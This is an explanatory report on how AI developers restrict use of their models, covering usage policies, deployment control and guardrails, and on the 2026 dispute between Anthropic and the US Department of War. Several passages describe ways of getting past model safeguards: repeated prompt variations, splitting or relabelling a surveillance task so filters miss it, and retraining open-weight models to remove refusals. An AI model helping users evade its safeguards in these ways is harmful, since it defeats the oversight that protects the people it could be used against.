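# Usage restrictions, deployment control and government use of AI models

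## What developers can control: terms, access and model behaviour

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, given the right tools, carry out tasks for a user. A few companies build the most capable ones: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), which now publishes its terms under the name SpaceXSI. These companies mostly sell access to their models, subject to conditions. They prohibit some uses for every customer, and the standard example is help with a biological weapon. They allow other uses only for customers they have checked.

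Government bodies, from public health agencies to armed forces, also buy access to models, and in 2026 a dispute over the conditions became public. The US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) wanted the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The President then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), held that this was unlawful. Whether a developer can keep such limits depends first on what it can control, which varies a good deal with how it supplies the model.

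### Three means of control

A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a developer's model. Developers make it binding by writing it into their terms of service or licences, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The developer sets the policy alone for ordinary customers but may negotiate it with large ones. In both cases the customer promises to comply, but the promise alone does not prevent misuse. Someone has to notice a breach, which usually requires being able to read the customer's requests. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the customer can then face a warning, slower or narrower access, suspension or termination.

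Deployment control is the power to decide who gets a model, which version they get, and whose computers it runs on. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. People breach these controls by opening false accounts and reselling access, and whoever runs the sign-up and billing is best placed to spot this. A developer that hosts a model can also withdraw it. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models on the evening of 12 June 2026 and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The company's statement attributed the withdrawal to the US government, so parties other than the developer can also get a hosted model switched off.

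Safety guardrails act on the model's behaviour through training and filters. Training makes the model itself refuse some requests. These refusals are built into the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so they remain when the weights are copied to other computers. Filters are separate programs that run around the model. Many are classifiers, which score a request or an answer for a kind of harm and can trigger a block. The developer designs the filters, but whoever runs the computers ultimately decides whether they stay on.

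Guardrails do not stop all misuse, and they also block some legitimate work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, for example when a user sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get through. Anthropic gives that example in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) to explain why it wants prompts and answers from its strongest models kept for 30 days.

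### What the published policies ban

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence, harm to children and abuse of the platform. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a category for weapons, and only they had one for surveillance, censorship and law enforcement. Counting categories misses some restrictions, though. Google had no surveillance category but prohibited tracking people without their consent. Some terms have since changed. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since August, names biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction.

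Anthropic has the longest list. Under its current policy, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, customers may not use Claude to design weapons or write targeting software, to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest, or to track people without their consent. The ban on tracking extends to "analysis of previously collected data". Anthropic then reserves the right to sign looser contracts with some governments, if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. In Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page, the company lists what it weighs:

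- the model's suitability for the task
- the agency's legal authority
- the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- the degree of independent and democratic oversight

The help page gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what such a contract might allow, and keeps the bans on domestic surveillance and weapons design. According to the district court, the terms for the Department of War's work went further in January 2026 and also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, so published policies may not show what a government has actually signed.

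OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require the company's review and approval for every national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. OpenAI grants exceptions to other bans partner by partner. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* list what it will refuse regardless of the partner: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance largely by whether collection, analysis or monitoring is "unauthorized or unconstrained", so a programme with legal authority and some internal rules might fall outside the definition. OpenAI does not exclude military targeting as a category, but it promises to scrutinise such uses more closely.

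The other two policies are brief. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) fits on a page and allows exceptions for anyone where substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. SpaceXSI's policy prohibits espionage, stalking and doxing (exposing someone's private details) and has no clause on government customers.

### Four ways of supplying a model

On a developer's own service, customers send requests over the internet to a system the developer operates. In a commercial cloud, a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google hosts the model and sells access to it alongside other computing services. On a government's classified network, people with security clearances use the model on systems closed to the public. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it.

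| Way of supply | Usage policy | Deployment control | Safety guardrails | Who can see the requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Applies | Full | Training and filters | The developer |
| Commercial cloud | Applies, beside the cloud company's own terms | Shared with the cloud company | Training and filters | The cloud company; the developer only by arrangement |
| Classified network | As negotiated | Full before delivery; afterwards only if the developer still runs the system | Training; filters if the contract keeps them | The government; the developer only by arrangement |
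| Published weights | Only if the licence includes one | Ends at publication | Training, until someone removes it | Whoever runs the model |

### A worked example: purchased location records

Suppose a government agency has lawfully bought phone-location records on many citizens from a commercial data seller. It asks a model to combine them with other files to link each phone to a name, a home address and a history of places visited. This case is harder than one in which the purchase was unlawful.

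On Anthropic's own service, the request breaks the usage policy, which covers old data as well as live tracking. OpenAI required the agency to get approval before using its service. The model may refuse if the agency describes the task plainly, and a filter may flag it. But detection is the weak point, because matching two tables on a device number is everyday data work, and the agency could strip out the labels or send the job in pieces. The extra safeguards that Anthropic describes for its Fable models concentrate on hacking and biology. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations it retains. A reviewer gets access through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags a conversation, so one that isn't flagged probably goes unread. If Anthropic finds out about the breach, it can suspend the account on its own authority.

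If the request goes through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out models from several developers, Anthropic's policy and real-time classifiers still apply, but AWS holds the stored traffic. Developers have no access to the accounts in which AWS runs their models, according to AWS's *Data protection*. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, except that of some business customers with a temporary exemption. AWS may have its own staff review whatever the classifiers flag, and it does not share the stored text with the developer, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, customers had to let AWS share their prompts with Anthropic to use the model, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Today AWS would be the first to notice the location project, and it could demand an explanation and suspend the agency's access.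 Anthropic would depend on AWS to tell it about the project.

Cloud companies also have their own terms, such as Microsoft's *Code of Conduct* for its AI services, which may differ from the developer's. In 2023, OpenAI still banned military use. However, the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the ban did not apply, according to OpenAI employees cited in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

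On a classified network, the outcome depends on the contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause in OpenAI's contract that comes close to naming the example. It prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including by means of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also says that it serves the model only from the cloud, runs its own "safety stack" of filters and other technical safeguards, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. If all that works as OpenAI describes, a classifier could flag the request, an engineer could ask what it was for, and the company could terminate the contract. However, the clause covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so an agency might call its tracking incidental to some other purpose. The agreement also doesn't cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a new one.

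Other suppliers would have fewer controls. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts to Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, and its limits there are purely contractual. Axios reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that Google agreed in April 2026 to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had tried to prevent the deal, wrote that Google "can't veto usage", a criticism that Fortune (2026) also reported. Under either arrangement, the model might still refuse the location request because of its training. If it didn't, the only people in a position to notice would be the agency's lawyers, auditors and inspectors, who all work for the government.

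When a model's weights are published, an agency can download it without telling anyone. Licences vary. The hosting company Vercel lists Mistral's models, Google's Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 among those that anyone may use commercially, alter and pass on without thresholds. OpenAI's gpt-oss models come with a usage policy, but OpenAI cannot see what happens on the agency's machines. Training a model to refuse certain requests may hinder the agency for a while, but others can retrain a published model to get past its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out. The developer's last effective decision is therefore whether to publish. The agency would not lose much by using an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that these models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025,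 and matching location files hardly requires the best model available.

### What the limits might cost

To enforce its usage limits, a developer has to keep the model on systems it can monitor, review how customers use it, and be willing to cut them off. Customers may dislike this enough to leave. Anthropic began to retreat from its 30-day data retention rule in September 2026 after businesses objected that it made the strongest models hard to use with sensitive information, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

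The second risk is conflict with governments, which buy software and also write purchasing rules and laws. A draft US federal purchasing clause from March 2026 would have barred AI systems from refusing a request because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The June version dropped that language, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

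The third is losing ground to competitors. Fortune reported that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to Pentagon terms similar to Google's. If one of them takes on work that Anthropic has declined, Anthropic loses a customer and the location records may be combined anyway.

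## How Anthropic and the US Department of War fell out

The Department had already used Claude for about two years under the two limits that Anthropic refused to give up in 2026. During that time, it cleared Anthropic for secret work and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Much of what follows comes from an August order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which separates the facts that both sides accept from those they dispute.

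### Claude enters military systems

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, largely through Anthropic's partners. Amazon had been building cloud systems for classified material since a 2013 deal with the intelligence agencies, and it invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and spy agencies, then partnered with both companies to offer Claude on Palantir's systems. By late 2024, Anthropic had become the first major AI developer with a deal to work on classified US military networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

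The relationship grew closer in 2025. The Department started using Claude Gov in March. After 18 months of vetting, its security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In June the Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July and was to run for two years. In August, GSA announced a deal for Anthropic to supply all three branches of government.

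Anthropic has said that the military used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. The district court found that the Department did not treat the usage limits as a security risk throughout this period. The government's lawyers later pointed to one problem from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied.

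Relations with the White House were worse. In October 2025, David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Anthropic backed an AI safety bill in California while the White House was trying to override state AI laws, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked the administration's policy of allowing chip exports to China. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the later clash was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". There was little sign of this in the contract negotiations, which the court called "staid and respectful".

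### The talks over GenAI.mil

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's secure but unclassified AI platform. The Department told Anthropic it would first have to remove every usage restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

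Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanging emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Michael had held stock in Anthropic's rival xAI, according to financial disclosures cited in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

An early exchange went badly, and the two sides still disagree about what Amodei said. Michael asked him whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would get in the way if missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help to stop them. Albergotti (2026) reported both accounts of his answer in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration said Amodei had told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during such an attack. An Anthropic spokesman called that "patently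 false" and said that every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defence.

Michael later gave the court an account similar to the administration's, saying that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call them "in real time" for an exception to a red line. However, one of his emails, quoted by The Next Web, fits Anthropic's version. He told Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive", which suggests that Anthropic had offered an exception for defence and he had turned it down. Both accounts may be partly right if Anthropic offered a standing exception for missile defence and exceptions by phone for anything else.

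On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand on Anthropic to all AI suppliers. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. Any concession to Anthropic would be an exception to this department-wide policy. Hegseth also said that military AI should work "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and announced that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil.

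The emails grew blunter. After some weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a "revised POV". On 15 January, Amodei replied and explained in detail the guardrails he wanted. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Department's operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

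Both men also complained about the "noise" in the press. Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he gave The New York Times an interview on the subject on 12 February. Officials were also talking to reporters, and one told Axios that the Pentagon was considering cutting ties with Anthropic and was pressing four developers to accept an "all lawful purposes" standard (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). By the end of February, officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted that standard for unclassified work, and that xAI had also accepted it for classified work.

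### The question about Venezuela

In January, US forces used Claude, through Palantir's software, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Someone at Anthropic later asked Palantir how Claude had been used. According to Albergotti, a senior Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

The Pentagon took it seriously. Officials began to worry that Anthropic did not support their aims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026). Michael told Pirate Wires that this was the real "trigger point" in the talks, and that Anthropic had been "trying to get classified information". He said in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned whether it was proper to use the technology in the operation.

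The evidence for that reading is thin. The district court could not tell from the government's record whether the executive doubted the legality or morality of the operation or only wanted to know whether Claude was capable of the work. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and he wrote in March that the existing terms "clearly permitted" it. The government also accepts that, before it took any measures against the company, Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection. So neither side thought the raid had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. The Department was alarmed because a supplier had asked about an operation at all.

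### The deadline

Amodei and Hegseth met at the Pentagon on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting to the court, and the government has not disputed her account. She said that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but told Amodei that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. In her account, he did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. According to PBS, a person with knowledge of the meeting told the Associated Press that the tone was cordial and that Amodei did not budge on his two limits.

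Hegseth ended by threatening to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. The designation is a formal finding that a company's products endanger national security systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the dispute had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

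On Thursday the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the Department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and wanted only to use AI for "all lawful purposes". That evening Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted, though he accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He hoped to keep the contract with the two safeguards in place, and promised that Anthropic would otherwise help with a "smooth transition to another provider" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). He also told Michael that the Department's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Michael responded on X by accusing Amodei of having a "God-complex" and of wanting to control the US military personally.

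### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Department into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful while agencies phased out its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and added, "This decision is final." The formal paperwork came the following week. The four measures differed considerably in scope.

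| Measure | Whom it covered | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| President's post, 27 February | All federal agencies | An immediate end to all use of Anthropic's technology, with six months' grace for the Department of War and similar users |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military | No commercial activity with Anthropic, even outside military work; Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months |
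| Formal designation, 3 March | Suppliers to the Department's national security systems | Exclusion of Anthropic as contractor or subcontractor |
| Memorandum from the Department's Chief Information Officer, 5 March | The whole Department, and its contractors in their defence contracts | Removal of Anthropic's products from all Department systems within 180 days |

Hegseth's post was much broader than the designation he signed four days later. A company that sold boots to the army and used Claude for payroll would have had to drop Claude under the post, but not under the designation. Anthropic replied on the Friday night that the designation would be "legally unsound" and that no American company had publicly received one before, according to The Nightly's *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security*.

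Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude immediately. GSA suspended it on its government-wide AI service that Friday, and the federal personnel office blocked access. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

Michael set out the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He wrote that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to a threat in four steps. In his account, Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then claimed an "approval role" in operational decisions, then aired the dispute in the press, and finally questioned the use of its technology during an operation. By "approval role" he meant the phone call he says Anthropic asked for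 in December. Two of the four steps rest on conversations that Anthropic describes quite differently.

### Drafts after the break

Negotiations continued after the announcements. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed that the two sides had nearly reached a deal, and some were pressing him later that month to revive the talks.

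In public, Amodei wrote of "productive conversations" with the Department over the previous several days, while Michael posted that there was "no active" negotiation (Fortune, 2026). These statements could both be true if the talks collapsed soon after the email. On 4 March, The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to his staff on the day of the break, in which he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Department of "straight up lies". The leak may have ended the talks, but the court's record of them stops at Michael's email.

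### The removal of Claude

US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, so it could not simply be switched off. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 March that AI was helping them identify potential targets quickly, and almost three weeks later Axios described the use of Claude in the war as extensive. Michael has since said that the Pentagon made a mistake by relying on a single model, whoever made it.

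On 26 March, the district court suspended the orders while the case continued, but it left the Department free to change suppliers, and the Department kept replacing Anthropic. Other officials were becoming more open to working with the company. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it first offered for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on 17 April. According to news reports cited by the court, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, started using it around the same time.

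The 180 days ran out at the start of September, before the Department had finished moving off Anthropic's models. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the Department's classified use had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven, Palantir's system for military intelligence and targeting, had moved "months ago". He also said the change had "been great", and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either.

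That claim comes from the official who ran the negotiations, and no test results support it. Another US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to missing tools on GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models are worse.

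On 5 October 2026, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The lawsuits were still running. The district court had ruled for Anthropic in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting in a parallel case on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which remained open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

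## The case for limits set by the developer

The lawsuits are about how the government punished Anthropic, and the judges did not have to decide whether its two limits were a good idea. Amodei defended the limits in his January essay, in his emails to Michael and in the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), issued the day before the deadline. Civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and employees of rival developers later supported him in court briefs.

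Supporters of limits set by the developer hold that it may rule out a few uses for every customer, even when the customer is its own government and the use is legal. They give four arguments: the developer knows where its model is unreliable, surveillance law was written before AI could combine scattered data, a seller may choose what it sells, and some lawful uses are wrong. Supporters often treat these as one argument, but different facts would defeat each of them. Anthropic's two red lines (uses it says it will not permit to any customer) also do not rest on the same arguments.

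### Knowing where the model fails

Language models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when a model works with little human supervision. The developer sees many of these failures in training and testing, before any customer does. Amodei used this argument mainly against fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He wrote that today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough" to run them. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, which he called vital to the defence of democracy.

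Some employees of Anthropic's competitors agree with him. On 9 March, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. They wrote that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", as quoted in Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*. They signed as individuals while their employers were competing for the same Pentagon work, which gives their agreement some weight. But they also had an interest in the outcome, as they warned that punishing a leading AI company would hurt American competitiveness in the field, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*.

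Anthropic probably knows more than anyone about how Claude fails in general, but the Department knows more about how Claude performs on military work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud companies and the Department test each new Claude model before it goes into use, with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Its judgement should therefore carry most weight for uses that nobody has yet tried.

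This argument will also stop applying once models are reliable enough, and Amodei seems to accept that. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the Department on making the models more reliable, an offer he said it had not accepted. But his statement doesn't include a test or error rate for deciding when they are reliable enough. Anthropic would apparently decide for itself when its objection no longer applied, and a military customer has good reason to dislike that.

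### Old law and scattered data

Amodei's argument about surveillance starts from a gap in the law that lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do so for everyone.

The earlier example of purchased location records is close to actual practice. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two privacy campaign groups, described several cases in a brief included in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department, acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying US smartphone location data for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. X-Mode, a data supplier, paid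 developers to put its tracking code in their apps, including a Muslim prayer app, and sold the location data to US military customers.

Existing law covers little of this. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what the government can demand from communications companies, but does not apply to data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's phone-location history. The Defense Intelligence Agency reads that ruling narrowly, as not addressing purchases. Until recently, the time the work took gave most people some protection, because few agencies would have analysts spend weeks on someone of no particular interest. A model that does the same work in moments removes that protection without any change in the law.

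ACLU and CDT add that the executive branch often decides in secret what "lawful" means. Their best example is the National Security Agency's collection of records of nearly every phone call to, from or within the United States. The program lasted almost a decade and relied on a law that covered only records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The government privately interpreted "relevant" to cover records of essentially all domestic calls. A contract that allows every lawful use would presumably allow whatever the agency's lawyers approve, at least until a court learns of it.

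The employees of Google and OpenAI concluded that developers' terms matter more when there is no public law. Their brief describes a "legal vacuum" in a passage reproduced in *Legal Brief by OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (2026). Despite that title, OpenAI itself did not sign the brief. An opponent could reply that Congress knows about the purchases and has not stopped them. Amodei himself says that members of both parties have objected to the practice. "The law has not caught up" is therefore partly a claim about what the law should be.

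New legislation could end this argument. If Congress banned the practice, Anthropic's limit would add little. If Congress debated AI surveillance and expressly allowed it, Anthropic could no longer argue that the law is outdated and would have to say that Congress was wrong.

### A seller's freedom

The most modest argument for developer limits is that a company may decline to sell something for a given purpose, just as a buyer may go elsewhere. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and states that Anthropic "has never challenged that fundamental prerogative". Anthropic has used its own right to refuse a sale elsewhere. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

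People can defend Anthropic's right to refuse without thinking its limits are wise, which may be why its supporters in the appeals court were so varied. By 22 April they included retired senior officers, 149 former judges and the libertarian Cato Institute, and no outside party had filed a brief supporting the Department. Their support for Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that the limits themselves are wise.

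The argument from a seller's freedom works best before a sale. By February 2026 the Department was running Claude on classified systems and about to use it in a war, and a supplier that refuses at that point can do real damage. Amodei's offer to help with the move to another supplier, and to keep Claude available in the meantime, solves most of this problem. But the argument gives other sellers no reason to refuse as well, so Anthropic needs one of the other arguments to persuade them.

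### Lawful but wrong

Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", a claim that does not depend on what the law permits. In his January essay, he argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He thought it "frighteningly plausible" that a government could generate a list of everyone who disagrees with it.

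Better models make that list more accurate. The progress that wears away the reliability argument therefore strengthens the moral argument against surveillance.

Fourteen Catholic theologians and ethicists told the court that Anthropic's refusal was a sign of ethical responsibility and not a security risk, according to Zeale's *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists support AI company’s suit against government*.

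A moral argument doesn't go out of date, but people don't agree on who should judge it. A general who thinks that AI surveillance will prevent a terrorist attack also has moral reasons. Anthropic's moral lines don't quite match its contract terms. The essay drew absolute lines against domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people, yet Anthropic did not insist on a ban on propaganda in its talks with the Department. If conviction alone had set the red lines, they should have included that ban. Perhaps Anthropic thought the Department was unlikely to ask to use its models for propaganda.

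The surveillance limit rests mainly on the moral argument and the gap in the law. Reliability is a smaller reason, since Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The weapons limit rests mainly on reliability. Amodei has not taken the view that a machine must never decide alone to kill, which would justify keeping the limit however good the models became.

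Amodei has a second worry about autonomous weapons, which better models would not remove. His essay treats these weapons as a more complicated case than surveillance, and The Decoder reports that his main concern was too few "fingers on the button". An army needs many people to carry out an order, and some of them can refuse, whereas a swarm of autonomous drones might need only a handful. Amodei wants oversight and guardrails rather than a permanent ban. A contract could therefore set a test standard and a review date for the weapons limit. Neither would help with surveillance, because Anthropic objects to the system even when it works.

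### An unelected company

Hegseth wrote in a post on 27 February that the President and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Some people who admire Anthropic's stand share this worry. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic resisted more forcefully than any major AI company had resisted a government before. But he thinks the use of AI to find bombing targets should depend on legislatures, treaties and the public, not on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

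Anthropic's defenders can reply that its limits bind only those who choose to buy Claude. The company cannot stop the Department from using another model, and Congress can overrule it by passing a law. Under an "any lawful use" standard, the public would not decide either, because officials and their lawyers would settle whatever Congress has not addressed, sometimes in secret. Amodei also says that companies should not make the final decision. In June he told Bloomberg that he was scared of companies having this technology and of government having it, and called for basic regulation.

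These replies work well against Hegseth but less well against Abiri, who wants neither a company nor the executive branch to decide alone. He points to a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to help write principles for a model. The resulting principles overlapped with the company's own by only about half. The experiment did not test opinion on weapons or spying, but it is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's judgement matches the public's. Developers' limits are easier to defend as a stopgap until Congress acts than as a permanent arrangement.

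### People the surveillance limit leaves out

Anthropic supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so its surveillance limit does not protect most of the world's population. Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law, a group that brings legal cases over harms from technology, says the limit also permits "mass surveillance of non-citizens in the U.S." (Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026)). Whether she is right depends on the limit's wording. Amodei's statement refers to "mass domestic surveillance", which could cover everyone in the country, but the district court uses the Department's terms and describes a ban on mass surveillance "of Americans", which might not cover non-citizens.

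The best defence of the narrower limit is that a government that watches its own citizens can find and silence its opponents before they vote it out. Foreign intelligence poses less of that danger, and every major state collects it. This is a reason to treat people abroad differently, but it is a weaker reason to leave out immigrants, whom the same government can arrest and deport.

Anthropic partly protects immigrants by choosing its customers. Amodei said in June that the company does not work with the immigration enforcement agency ICE, through Palantir or anyone else, or with the border agency CBP. Neither refusal is part of the red line, so Anthropic could presumably reverse either one without changing that line.

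The protection for Americans may also be incomplete. The ACLU and CDT, who support Anthropic, cite press reports that the company has not objected to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. One part of that law allows the government to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Surveillance under that part has nearly 300,000 targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, many of them with Americans.

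### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile, reportedly American, hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Iranian authorities and Amnesty International counted 168 dead, while an Iranian prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 students, according to The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*. In June the Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

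At the time, US Central Command was using Claude, one of several AI tools in Palantir's Maven system, to help generate "points of interest" for its operations. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 by 6 April. No public evidence shows whether Claude had any part in choosing the school.

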